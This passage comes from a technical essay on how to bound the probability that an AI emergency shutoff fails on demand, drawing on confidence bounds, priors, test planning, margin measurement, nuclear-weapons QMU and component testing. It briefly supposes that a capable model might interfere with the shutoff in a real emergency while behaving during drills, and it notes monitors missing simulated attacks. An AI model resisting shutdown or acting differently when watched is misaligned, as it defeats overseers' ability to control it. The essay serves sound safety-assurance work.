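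The 95% still describes the method, not this particular shutoff. Suppose a hundred developers each run five tests on shutoffs that fail half the time. About three of them will see five passes and report the 45% bound, which is wrong. The other 97 or so will see at least one failure and report a higher bound, which is correct, so the method is still right at least 95% of the time.

The 45% figure is an upper bound on the pfd, not an estimate of it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the same formula with the reminder that "a bound is not a measurement". Five passes would start to look surprising if the pfd were 45%, but the shutoff may be far more reliable than that. A regulator would be wrong to conclude from this figure that the shutoff fails nearly half the time, and a developer would be just as wrong to conclude that it never fails.

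### One failure, and why ordinary error bars break down

Suppose instead that the shutoff had failed one of the five tests. The *exact* or *Clopper-Pearson* bound, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934, extends the same reasoning. It is the pfd at which a result this good or better, meaning no failures or one, has a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^5 + 5p(1 − p)^4 = 0.05

The first term is the chance of five passes. The second is the chance of exactly one failure, which could occur in any of the five tests. The solution is p = 65.7%, so one failure raises the bound from 45% to about 66%.

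Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. For five passes, that interval runs from 0 to 52%. The 45% limit is also correct, but a developer should not quote it next to a rival's 52% as if its own shutoff had done better.

Many people would instead calculate an error bar by adding and subtracting about two standard errors from the observed failure rate, where the standard error is the square root of rate × (1 − rate) / n. This method relies on the Central Limit Theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Anthropic recommends it for model evaluations, which often have hundreds or thousands of questions.

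The usual 95% confidence interval, the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives nonsensical results with five tests. After five passes, the observed rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval puts the probability of failure on demand (pfd) at exactly 0% with no uncertainty. After one failure in five, the interval runs from −15% to 55%, even though a probability can't be negative.

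Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in a real test of 20 questions about tool use. They then drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual method's 95% intervals contained it much less than 95% of the time at small sizes, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 results. The *bootstrap*, which resamples the observed results to see how much they vary, also did badly. It would be useless for the shutoff because resampling five passes can only produce more passes.

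Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson* interval, an older approximation that works much better near zero. They consider the exact interval too wide in practice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results, based on a score that combines accuracy and narrowness.

That advice is good for comparing models but less suited to safety claims. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound for five passes is 35%. A shutoff with a pfd of 36% would pass all five tests 11% of the time, and its developer would then wrongly state that the pfd is at most 35%. The Wilson method can be right 95% of the time on average across many possible pfds and still be wrong this often for some of them. The exact bound is wrong at most 5% of the time whatever the pfd is, so a regulator who doesn't know the pfd has good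 reason to accept a looser bound.

### Why default priors disagree

Some assessors want the probability that the pfd is low, which no confidence bound can give them. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach for this reason in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They call the classical reading of a confidence statement "rather contrived" because it depends on experiments that nobody performed. The Bayesian approach requires a prior, and an assessor who wants to avoid arguing about it may choose a standard prior meant to express ignorance.

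The *uniform prior* treats every pfd from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The *Jeffreys prior* puts more weight near both ends. Statisticians like it because it gives consistent answers whether the assessor works with the pfd or a transformation of it, such as the odds. After five passes, the two priors lead to quite different conclusions, even though both sound neutral.

| Method | 95% upper bound | Average pfd | Probability that the pfd is below 10% | Probability that the pfd is below 1% |
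|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact confidence bound | 45% | none | none | none |
| Uniform prior | 39% | 14% | 47% | 6% |
| Jeffreys prior | 31% | 8% | 71% | 25% |

The last column is the most troubling because two assessors who both claim to know nothing beforehand see the same five drills, yet disagree by a factor of four about the probability that the shutoff is 99% reliable.

The difference comes from the priors. Before any test, the uniform prior gives a 1% probability to a pfd below 1%, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 6%. Five passes eliminate most of the high values but hardly distinguish among the low ones, since a shutoff with a pfd of 1% and one with a pfd of 0.1% both pass nearly every time. So the posterior keeps almost the same shape as the prior at the low end.

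The exact bound fits the same pattern. Bowyer and colleagues note that it matches a Bayesian interval with the uniform prior removed. When there are no failures, the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra pass, so the Bayesian bound with that prior after five tests equals the exact bound after six.

The choice of prior still makes some difference after many passes. After 299, the exact and uniform bounds are both about 1%, while the Jeffreys bound is 0.64%. Littlewood and Strigini describe an extreme case, in which ignorance about a failure rate is expressed by making the prior as weak as the mathematics allows, so that the result depends as much as possible on the data. This popular approach works if the tests have produced some failures, but if they have produced none, the posterior is not a valid probability distribution. They use a flat prior instead, and admit that it is rather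 unrealistic.

An assessor who uses a default prior should therefore report results under at least two such priors, along with the exact bound. If the verdict differs among these results, the five tests are not enough to settle it, and the assessor needs a prior based on evidence.

### How many tests to plan

Solving the zero-failure formula for n gives the number of passes needed to show, with confidence c, that the failure rate is no higher than a target. That number is ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − target), rounded up. For a plan that allows one failure, the exact bound gives the number of tests needed.

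| Target: pfd no higher than | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The developer has to choose the target because no major framework for regulating AI specifies an acceptable level of risk in numbers, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). Other industries have such numbers. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment. The standard's lowest safety level covers pfds between 1% and 10%, and a system qualifies from its record after 300 demands without a failure. That is enough to show, at 95% confidence, a pfd of 1%, the strict end of the range. At five drills a year, the developer of the example shutoff would need 60 years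 to complete 300 drills, and almost 12 years to meet even the 5% target.

Allowing one failure adds more than half to the number of tests, but it makes a good mechanism less likely to be rejected by chance. Suppose the target is a pfd of 10% and the shutoff's true pfd is 2%. The shutoff has a 56% chance of getting through 29 tests without a failure, so it would be rejected nearly half the time despite meeting the target. With 46 tests and one failure allowed, its chance of passing rises to 77%.

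The developer has to choose between the plans before testing starts, because choosing later is a mild form of stopping when the results look good. If it runs 29 tests, sees one failure and then extends the series to 46, a shutoff with a pfd of 10% gets two chances to qualify, and its probability of qualifying rises from just under 5% to about 7%.

A more harmful form is to keep testing until the shutoff has passed five times in a row and report only those five. A shutoff that fails half the time has a 3% chance of passing five planned tests, but a 25% chance of passing five in a row somewhere in 20 tests. If the developer keeps testing indefinitely, it is certain to get five straight passes eventually, after an average of 62 tests. The developer may not intend to deceive anyone, and may sincerely regard each earlier failure as an early problem to be fixed. If it repaired something after each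 failure, it is unclear where the count should restart.

Constant checking can be even more misleading. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) reports 2,000 simulations in which an evaluator looked for a difference that did not exist. The evaluator recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every hand of a game, starting with the thirtieth, and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. It announced a false finding in 1,227 of the simulations (61%), and half of those announcements came within 59 hands.

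Some intervals remain valid whenever the tester decides to stop. Ray and Thakkar (2026) use one in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* to measure how often software fails. These intervals are wider than those for a plan fixed in advance. One simple version, which averages the probability of the results over all possible pfds, gives an upper bound of 62% after five passes, compared with 45% for a fixed plan. With so few tests, it is better to write down the number of tests in advance and keep to it.

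A Bayesian posterior does not depend on the stopping rule if the developer reports every test and the prior is sound. This has made Bayesian stopping rules attractive for model evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a program that stops when the interval becomes narrow enough, and warns that this rule targets precision and does not guarantee accuracy. With pass-or-fail tests, intervals are narrowest when nearly all results are the same, so the rule tends to stop testing sooner after a run of passes than after mixed results.

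### The limits argued in 1993

Aircraft makers faced the same problem in the early 1990s, when they were putting software in control of systems whose failure could kill everyone on board. A typical requirement was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Two papers published in 1993 examined whether anyone could show that a program met this requirement.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one.

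As a shortcut, they also considered repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also saw diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

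Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, which is that testing may be enough for a system that acts rarely but can be tested very quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. An emergency shutoff also acts rarely. If it faces one demand a decade and society can accept one failure a century, a pfd of 10% is enough, and 29 passes would show it. But full tests of a shutoff are slow and disruptive, so the exception doesn't cover it.

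Littlewood and Strigini argue that an observer with no useful prior belief who has watched a system run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run for the same period again without failing. In the shutoff example, with a uniform prior, five passes give even odds that the shutoff will work on all of its next six demands. To be confident about a thousand demands, the observer would need either about a thousand tests or a strong prior belief.

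They showed how strong that belief has to be. Suppose a system is required to have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has run for a thousand without failing. One prior that leads to the conclusion that the system meets this requirement already gave it a 46% chance before testing. The thousand hours of testing added only four percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their 1993 paper did not set a fixed limit beyond which no claim is credible, such as a probability of failure on demand of one in 10,000, though readers have often taken it that way. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, and it moves as technology improves. By 2011, faster computers had already made it possible to run vast numbers of simulated tests, which shifts the main doubt to the simulator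 and to the program that decides whether each answer was right. Littlewood and Strigini stand by their basic message, but say that if they rewrote the paper they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim.

### Whether software can have a failure probability

Some engineers reject the whole calculation for software. A metal part fails when it wears out or cracks, which is partly a matter of chance, but a program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. Daniels and Tudor argue that a program's reliability is therefore either 1 or 0, and that statisticians have borrowed a method from hardware that does not apply to software. Engineering standards also differ on this. IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence about software, while the aviation standard DO-178C does not accept failure rates derived from such evidence.

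Butler and Finelli, who were not optimistic about testing, had already answered the first part. They agreed that in one sense "software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". But the inputs come from outside the program, and nobody knows which will come next. Ray and Thakkar therefore define a program's probability of failure by taking the fixed set of all inputs on which it fails and adding up the probabilities that those inputs will arise in use.

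For example, suppose the software that sends the shutdown command always fails when more than 2,000 jobs are running, and never otherwise. This fault is not random, but if 3% of demands arise under that condition, it contributes 0.03 to the probability of failure on demand (pfd). The example shutoff also depends on people, who are not deterministic in any practical sense, so the objection applies to only part of it.

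Daniels and Tudor have a better argument against the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. They describe a program with a counter that can't go above 65,535. It works that many times and fails on the next. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

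These examples show that a long record can come entirely from conditions in which a fault is harmless. They do not show that the programs lack a failure probability. Testers can fix the problem by treating the date and the system's internal state as part of each demand and drawing them at random along with everything else, though Daniels and Tudor are right that it is hard to list everything that matters. They are wrong to say that the models require a record without failures, since the exact bound allows any number of failures as long as nobody changes the software between tests.

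They prefer evidence that developers built the software properly. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini respected this position but thought it left the question open. Two engineers who disagree about which development practices are best still have to argue about how often the resulting systems will fail, which is an argument about probability.

Suppose the example shutoff's command system relies on a security certificate that expires next March. All five drills take place this year and succeed, but every demand after the expiry date will fail. The 45% bound does not apply to those demands, because none of the tests could have come from that period. The developer should run some drills with the system clock set past the expiry date, or limit the claim to demands that arise before it.

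## Learning more from each full test by measuring margins

The example shutoff finished its five drills in 31, 35, 38, 42 and 44 minutes, but the 45% upper bound reflects only that it passed all five. The bound would be the same if every drill had taken 59 minutes. A developer should also use the times, because they show how close the shutoff came to failing.

Sandia National Laboratories engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Its tests of stored weapons produced physical measurements, but staff mostly reported the results as passes or failures, according to *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007). Around 2001, Sandia began analysing the measurements themselves, partly because its engineers had lost track of how much *margin* the original designers had built in. The margin is the difference between measured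 performance and the point at which the mechanism would fail. For the example shutoff, it averages 60 − 38 = 22 minutes.

### From five times to a failure rate

Whether 22 minutes is a comfortable margin depends on how much the times vary. The five drill times differ from their mean by −7, −3, 0, 4 and 6 minutes, which gives a sample standard deviation of 5.24 minutes. The limit is therefore 4.2 standard deviations above the mean.

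If the times followed a normal distribution with a true mean of 38 minutes and a true standard deviation of 5.2 minutes, only about one run in 70,000 would miss the limit. But five runs are too few to establish either number. At 95% confidence, the true standard deviation could be as high as 12.4 minutes.

A *one-sided tolerance bound* allows for this uncertainty. With a stated confidence, at least a stated share of all runs will fall below it. The bound equals the sample mean plus k sample standard deviations, where the *tolerance factor* k depends on the share, the confidence and the number of tests.

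To find k, suppose that exactly 95% of runs finish within the limit. The limit is then 1.645 true standard deviations above the true mean. A developer who runs five drills will measure a different gap, because the sample mean and standard deviation differ from the true values by chance. The measured gap multiplied by √5 follows the noncentral t distribution. *A Note on Computing Extreme Tail Probabilities of the Noncentral T Distribution* (2013) explains that this distribution is the usual source of such limits. Here it has four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of tests) and a shift of √5 × 1.645 = 3.68. 95% of results fall below 9.40, and dividing by √5 gives k = 4.20.

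The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives 4.202 as the gap needed in this case. The measured gap is 4.195, so the example just misses the 95% mark. The developer can claim, at 95% confidence, that about 95% of runs finish in time, which puts the upper bound on the pfd at about 5%. The five passes alone support a claim of only 55%, or an upper bound of 45%. Without measuring margins, reaching the 5% bound would take 59 straight passes.

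This gain is large but sensitive to the data. If the slowest drill had taken 50 minutes instead of 44, the shutoff would still have passed all five drills, but the gap would have shrunk to 2.9 standard deviations and the share of runs within the limit would have fallen to about 85%.

### What the normal curve assumes

No drill took between 44 and 60 minutes, so the calculation's estimates for that range come entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) warns that the same method can give falsely reassuring bounds when the sample is small and the true distribution is skewed.

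Response times are often skewed, because a response can be very late but cannot take negative time. A common way to allow for this is to assume that the logarithms of the times are normally distributed. The limit is then only 3.3 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale, and the upper bound on the pfd rises from 5% to 11%. Five response times are too few to show which assumption is right.

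A rare delay would cause a larger error. Suppose one run in eight takes an extra hour. Five drills would miss the delay slightly more than half the time (0.875^5 ≈ 0.51), and the developer might then report a bound of 5% for a shutoff that fails on at least 12.5% of demands. Diegert and colleagues recommend plotting the measurements and testing them for normality, but they note that unusually heavy tails are hard to detect even in samples of moderate size. With five drills, a normality test would probably find nothing wrong even if the response times weren't normally distributed. An assessor who accepts the 5% should have some other reason to believe they are, such as hundreds of response times from ordinary alarms.

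The calculation also assumes that the shutoff isn't changing. The times above are listed from fastest to slowest. If the drills had taken place in that order, the shutoff would be slowing by about 3.3 minutes a drill and would reach the limit at around the tenth drill. Five different times fall in ascending order by chance only once in 120 series, so the developer would have to look for a cause before calculating any bound.

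Diegert and colleagues work through an example with 86 measurements of a component at various ages. The mean was 3.8 standard deviations inside the upper limit, but it moved towards the limit as the component aged. They estimated that one unit in 200 would exceed the limit at 24 years old, with a 90% interval from about 20 to 33 years. If the tests had recorded only passes and failures, this drift would not have been visible until the first failure.

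### Failures that have no time

The tolerance bound covers only one kind of failure, finishing late. If the stop command never reaches a group of machines, there is no finishing time to fit, so the normal distribution in effect gives this failure a probability of zero.

Let q be the chance that the command never arrives, and s the chance that the shutoff finishes late when the command does arrive. The pfd is then q + (1 − q) × s. The measured times give an upper bound of about 5% on s. The only evidence about q is that the command arrived in all five drills, so q could be as high as 45%. Even if s were known to be zero, the upper bound on the pfd would still be 45%, so this one all-or-nothing failure mode cancels the whole gain from measuring times.

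Failures of this kind may also be more common. Diegert and colleagues report that weapons in the stockpile had such large margins that ordinary variation almost never made a component fall short in tests. Most failures came from mistakes in production or assembly. AI monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic's monitoring missed half of the simulated attacks every time, and a shutoff that receives no alarm doesn't run at all, rather than running a few minutes late.

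A developer can sometimes replace a yes-or-no outcome with a measurement. If the procedure allows six attempts at sending the command, the number of attempts used in each drill shows how close the stage came to failing. If four drills needed one attempt each and a fifth needed five, that would be a clear warning, even though all five count as passes. Many monitoring programs give each event a suspicion score and raise an alarm above a set level, so the developer can record how far the score exceeded that level.

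These measurements help with failures that develop gradually, but not with faults that make a command fail completely the first time anyone sends it, such as an alarm identifying a model by a name that the command system can't recognise. For such faults the developer needs many more trials of the stage concerned, which component tests can provide cheaply if the fault lies within one stage.

### Timing each stage

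The total time shows how much margin there was but not which stages used it up. If the organisers note when each stage begins and ends, every full test also gives a time for each of the five stages, with almost no extra effort. In the example shutoff, the stage times could look like this.

| Stage | Minutes in the five drills | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 6, 7, 5, 8, 6 | 6.4 |
| Authorise | 8, 12, 15, 17, 19 | 14.2 |
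| Send the command | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.2 |
| Cut compute and network | 5, 5, 5, 6, 5 | 5.2 |
| Confirm | 10, 9, 11, 9, 11 | 10.0 |
| Total | 31, 35, 38, 42, 44 | 38.0 |

Nearly all the variation comes from authorisation, which took between 8 and 19 minutes, while no other stage varied by more than three. Faster network equipment would therefore save very little time. The developer could instead name a deputy who may order the shutdown if the first person has not answered within ten minutes.

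The table also weakens the case for the normal curve, because the total depends mostly on how long one person takes to answer and decide, and such delays can easily have a long tail. The 11% bound from the logarithms therefore looks more believable than the 5% bound. Both could still be too low, because the only approver might be asleep or on a flight.

The developer should decide what to record before the first drill, because it can't go back and take a measurement it missed. It should also keep the raw records, since it may later need a detail that seemed unimportant at the time to answer a new question.

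### Testing beyond the expected load

Time is only one kind of margin. A shutoff may also fail because too many machines are running, too many alarms arrive at once or the network is congested. An *overload test* raises one of these conditions step by step above its expected level until something fails.

Diegert and colleagues distinguish the strength that engineers have proved from the actual strength. When a component survives every test at the required load, engineers have proved that it can bear that load, but they often haven't measured the higher load at which it would break. Two shutoffs that each stop 1,500 jobs may look equally good, even if one would fail at 1,600 jobs and the other at 15,000.

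In the earlier example, a fault blocks the stop command whenever more than 2,000 jobs are running, which is the case on 3% of demands. Five randomly drawn drills have only a 14% chance of including such a case. Timing those drills would not reveal the fault if they all ran below that limit, because the command may take two minutes at both 500 and 1,900 jobs. One test at 2,500 jobs would expose it. The developer could probably run that test with dummy jobs on the sending stage alone, without stopping the fleet.

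An overload test can find a limit only if someone thought to push the relevant condition. Adding more jobs, for example, would not reveal an expired security certificate. A failure at five times the expected load is weak evidence about the pfd, so the developer should keep overload tests separate from the randomly drawn ones and report the level at which failure began. If that level is only slightly above the busiest day on record, the shutoff needs more work even though it has passed every ordinary drill.

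### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States has relied on margins more heavily than any AI developer is likely to. It stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but the directors of three national laboratories must still report every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume. Since 2001 the laboratories have organised part of their evidence using a framework called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU), according to the National Academies' *Overview* of the method.

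Analysts divide the explosion into a chain of events and define a *performance gate* for each critical one, a range that some quantity must fall within for the weapon to work. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a review by the JASON group of scientific advisers, explain the idea with a petrol engine. A spark above a certain energy ignites the fuel, and the energy released then hardly depends on the spark's strength. Below that energy, the fuel doesn't burn. The steep drop in energy released at this threshold is a *cliff*, and the purpose of QMU is to establish how far each gate is from its cliff.

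In an example from the National Academies, a detonator needs 100 volts, and tests of many detonators show that the required voltage varies by no more than 5 volts. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin M is 150 − 100 = 50 volts, the total uncertainty U is 10 + 5 = 15 volts, and the ratio M/U is 3.3. A ratio well above 1 is grounds for confidence, while a ratio near or below 1 is a reason to investigate further.

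A mechanism with a higher ratio can still be more likely to fail, because the ratio doesn't show how many tests it is based on or whether U is a hard limit or one standard deviation. The example shutoff has a margin of 22 minutes and a standard deviation of 5.2 minutes, so its ratio is 4.2, higher than the detonator's. Yet it could be late on 5% of demands, even if its times are normally distributed. If the detonator's uncertainties are true limits, it always receives at least 140 volts and never needs more than 105, so it cannot fail for lack of voltage.

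The definition of M varies too. Eardley and colleagues define the margin as what remains after subtracting the uncertainty, which would reduce the detonator's ratio from 3.3 to 2.3. On their definition, a ratio above 2 means more than 99.8% assurance if U is the standard deviation of a normal distribution. They add that a distribution with long tails requires a far higher ratio. They mention the Lorentzian curve, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. If U is the half-width of that curve, a ratio of 2 would leave about a 10% chance of failure.

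### Simulation and the archive of past tests

Engineers can fire many detonators, but they cannot set off the weapon's nuclear stages. The laboratories estimate margins for those stages with computer simulations that combine physical theory, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and data from past nuclear tests. Analysts run the simulations many times with slightly different inputs to see how much the results vary, then compare the results with the past test data.

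The physics is incomplete, so the programs contain four adjustable settings, called knobs, that analysts tune until the results match past tests. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* calls these knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of the nuclear explosive process. A simulation tuned to old tests may also be inaccurate for a weapon that differs from the tested ones, and the reviewers found no clear way, other than expert judgement, to tell how much difference is too much.

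Eardley and colleagues count nearly 1,200 American tests since 1945, but few examined the same function in the same type of weapon, and the instruments mostly recorded overall results such as the explosive yield. They conclude that the tests are too few, and cover too little of what each type of weapon does, for ordinary statistics, and that resuming testing would not change this. The National Academies add that the testers rarely ran a weapon near the point where it would fail. The testers mostly did not time the stages or look for the cliffs, and their successors cannot go back and do so. A developer that can still run full tests should do both.

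### What the reviewers found

Both reviews supported the framework. In 2005 JASON considered it unfinished but highly promising. In the weapons JASON examined, most of the known failure modes had ratios between 2 and 10. At least one component had an unsatisfactory ratio, and the laboratories changed its design to increase the margin, with an acceptable reduction in the margin elsewhere. In 2008 the National Academies' committee called QMU sound and valuable. Using QMU had led the laboratories to quantify their uncertainties as well as their margins, and it helped them decide where to spend money and when to replace ageing parts.

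The reviewers' main complaint was about U. The laboratories had concentrated on how the simulations respond to uncertain inputs, and had not separately estimated the errors from missing physics or from the computation. They had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two, and had not finished identifying the gates. A missing gate is the most serious of these faults, because nobody can calculate a margin for a failure mode that hasn't been listed.

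The committee also warned that "90%" can mean two things. In one case, 90% of the devices work and the rest fail because of differences in manufacture. In the other, analysts are 90% sure that every device works and allow a 10% chance that none does. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first case but leaves it at 90% in the second. Anyone who plans to install a second copy of a shutoff as a backup needs to know which case applies.

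Eardley and colleagues also asked whether outsiders should trust the experts' judgements. They suggested counting how often nuclear tests had surprised the people who planned them. From informal conversations, they guessed that this had happened in about 24 of 1,200 tests, or 2%, and they proposed that an independent historian establish the true number. The developer of a shutoff could count surprises too, by writing down the expected result and stage times before each drill, though five drills would again give only a rough estimate.

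Other specialists have warned against relying on the ratios alone. Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) argue in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* that a set of ratios hides how analysts arrived at each uncertainty, and that decision-makers should treat QMU as one input among several. Garrick doubts in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Perspective of QMU* that a single reliability number can build confidence in anything as complicated as a nuclear weapon.

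The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that the laboratories were better able to maintain the weapons without explosive tests than experts had expected ten years earlier. This is encouraging, but it is an expert judgement that nobody has checked by exploding a weapon. The best evidence for QMU is that it has helped engineers find and strengthen weak stages. There is much less evidence that it can produce a trustworthy failure rate.

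### What an AI shutoff lacks

A shutoff has no physical model comparable to the one for a warhead. Physics explains why a detonator that fires at 150 volts will also fire at 151, but no equation predicts how long a manager will hesitate before taking a service offline, or whether a program that handles 2,000 jobs can handle 2,001. A developer can simulate its network and work queues, but the simulation will be no more accurate than the developer's guesses about staff behaviour and undiscovered faults.

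The example shutoff has also had only five full tests, and the weapons laboratories found well over a thousand too few for statistics. Sandia can usually test enough copies of a part to analyse the results statistically, because the parts are built to one design and stay in storage for decades. A developer may replace the software in any stage of its shutoff as soon as next month, and earlier tests of that stage may then no longer apply. A capable model might also interfere with the shutoff in a real emergency after leaving it alone in every drill, whereas the physics of a warhead does not depend on whether it is being observed.

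The developer is better placed in two respects. It can still run full tests, with as many instruments as it likes, and its time limit is a number that it chose and wrote down. The threshold therefore adds nothing to U, though the time at which real harm begins may be much less certain. The developer can reasonably borrow the practice of listing the gates, measuring the margin at each and working on the narrowest. For the example shutoff, it could report the 5% as an upper bound on the chance of lateness alone, assuming the times are normally distributed, and give the 11% beside it. Until it has other evidence that the command always arrives, its upper bound on the pfd is still 45%.

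## Adding evidence from component tests

The example shutoff has passed five full tests and 300 component tests, and the developer could easily run thousands more component tests. How much these add to a reliability claim depends on whether the shutoff can fail in ways that testing each stage separately would not reveal.

### A chain in which every stage must work

The shutoff is a *series system*, which works only if all its stages work. Call the five stages' failure probabilities p₁ to p₅. If the stages fail independently of one another, the reliability of the whole chain is the product of the stage reliabilities:

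R = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The pfd is 1 − R. If each of the five stages failed on 2% of demands, the shutoff would fail on 9.6% of them (1 − 0.98^5).

The developer doesn't know the stage probabilities, but it can put a bound on R without estimating them one by one. If each stage goes through n tests, the chance that stage 1 passes all of its tests is (1 − p₁)^n, and likewise for the others. The chance that all five stages have clean records is the product of these terms, which is R^n. A shutoff with reliability R would also have a chance of R^n of passing n full tests. The two records are equally strong evidence about R, so the zero-failure formula applies with n = 60:

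1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

Sixty clean tests of each stage therefore give the same 95% upper bound as sixty clean full tests. The bound is the same whether the weakness lies in one stage or is spread over all five, because it depends only on the product R.

Engineers call this the Lindstrom-Madden method. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) proves the result for unequal numbers of tests, where the bound depends only on the stage with the fewest tests. With six clean tests of one component and eight of another, the 90% lower limit on reliability is 0.1^(1/6), or 68%, the same as for six tests of each. If the developer ran 600 tests of the stop command and left the other stages at 60, its bound would stay at 4.9%.

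Calculating a bound for each stage and adding them up instead, as many people would, gives a needlessly weak result. Each stage has a bound of 4.9%, so the total is 24%, which assumes that all five stages are as bad as their own records allow. A stage that fails 4.9% of the time has a 5% chance of passing sixty tests, so the chance that five such stages would all pass is 0.05^5, or about three in ten million. Even the 24% total isn't guaranteed to hold with 95% confidence, because each of the five bounds has its own chance of being wrong. Using 99% confidence for each stage would allow for that, but would raise the total to 37%. In Li's example with two components, separate bounds support a claim of only 42% reliability instead of 68%.

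The calculation is more complicated when some tests fail. By the Lindstrom-Madden method, one failure among the 300 component tests would raise the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%. Other methods give somewhat different answers. One of them, Maximus, converts the component results into an equivalent number of full tests and failures. A working group on the reliability of nuclear weapons developed it, and *Lower confidence bounds on system reliability using component data* describes it. *Comparison of three methods for calculating lower confidence limits on system reliability* reports simulations of 20 systems, in which Maximus generally did best for longer chains of reliable components with few tests each, which is close to the situation of a shutoff.

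### What the bound assumes

The bound barely depends on whether the stages fail independently. Even if they don't, the chance that at least one stage fails is at most p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅. The chance of 300 clean component tests is at most e^(−60 × that sum). Setting this equal to 5% limits the sum to ln(20)/60, or 5.0%, which is almost the same bound as before.

*Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) gives a general version for any arrangement of components. The bound is ln(1/α)/N, where α is 5% for 95% confidence. To find N, the analyst lists every combination of component failures that would bring the system down, adds up the tests of the components in each combination, and takes the smallest total. In a chain, one failed stage is enough, so N is the number of tests of the least-tested stage. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest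 the method for cases where full tests are impractical, for example because the subsystems are never all available at once.

The component tests have to be independent of one another and resemble real demands. This is easy to arrange for the stop command but difficult for the authorisation stage. A manager whom the developer pages sixty times in a month will soon expect the page and answer faster than in a real emergency. Sixty tests at random hours over a year, spread among everyone on the duty roster, would be much better evidence.

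The method also assumes that the shutoff can fail only if one of its stages fails. If this is wrong, the 4.9% may be far too low.

### The failures that only a full test can show

Let i be the chance that the shutoff fails on a demand even though every stage would have passed its own test. This is the *interface term*. The pfd is then

1 − (1 − i) × R

Component tests provide information about R but not about i, so only the five full tests limit i. The upper bound on the pfd is therefore 45% again, however many component tests the developer runs.

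This holds for any statistical method. Suppose a 95% method gave a ceiling of 30% after five clean full tests and a million clean component tests. A shutoff whose stages are perfect, but which fails on 40% of demands because two of them are incompatible, would certainly pass the component tests and would have a 7.8% chance (0.6^5) of passing the five full tests. For this shutoff, whose pfd is 40%, the method would therefore give too low a ceiling 7.8% of the time, and a 95% method may be wrong only 5% of the time. The same argument rules out every ceiling below 45.1%, because a shutoff with perfect stages and an interface term just above the ceiling would pass five full tests more than 5% of the time.

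Component tests become useful again once the developer has some other reason to believe that interface failures are rare. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the pfd after five full tests and a number of component tests, all with no failures. Each successful full test also counts as a pass for every stage, so a stage with sixty component tests has 65 passes. The calculation treats the limit on the interface term as certain.

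| Limit on the interface term | 60 component tests per stage | 600 component tests per stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| At most 20% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| At most 5% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| At most 1% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| No interface failures | 4.5% | 0.5% |

When the limit on interface failures is weak, running ten times as many component tests makes almost no difference. The developer of the example shutoff has already done enough component testing and should spend the next month working on the interfaces between stages.

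### Putting a limit on interface failures

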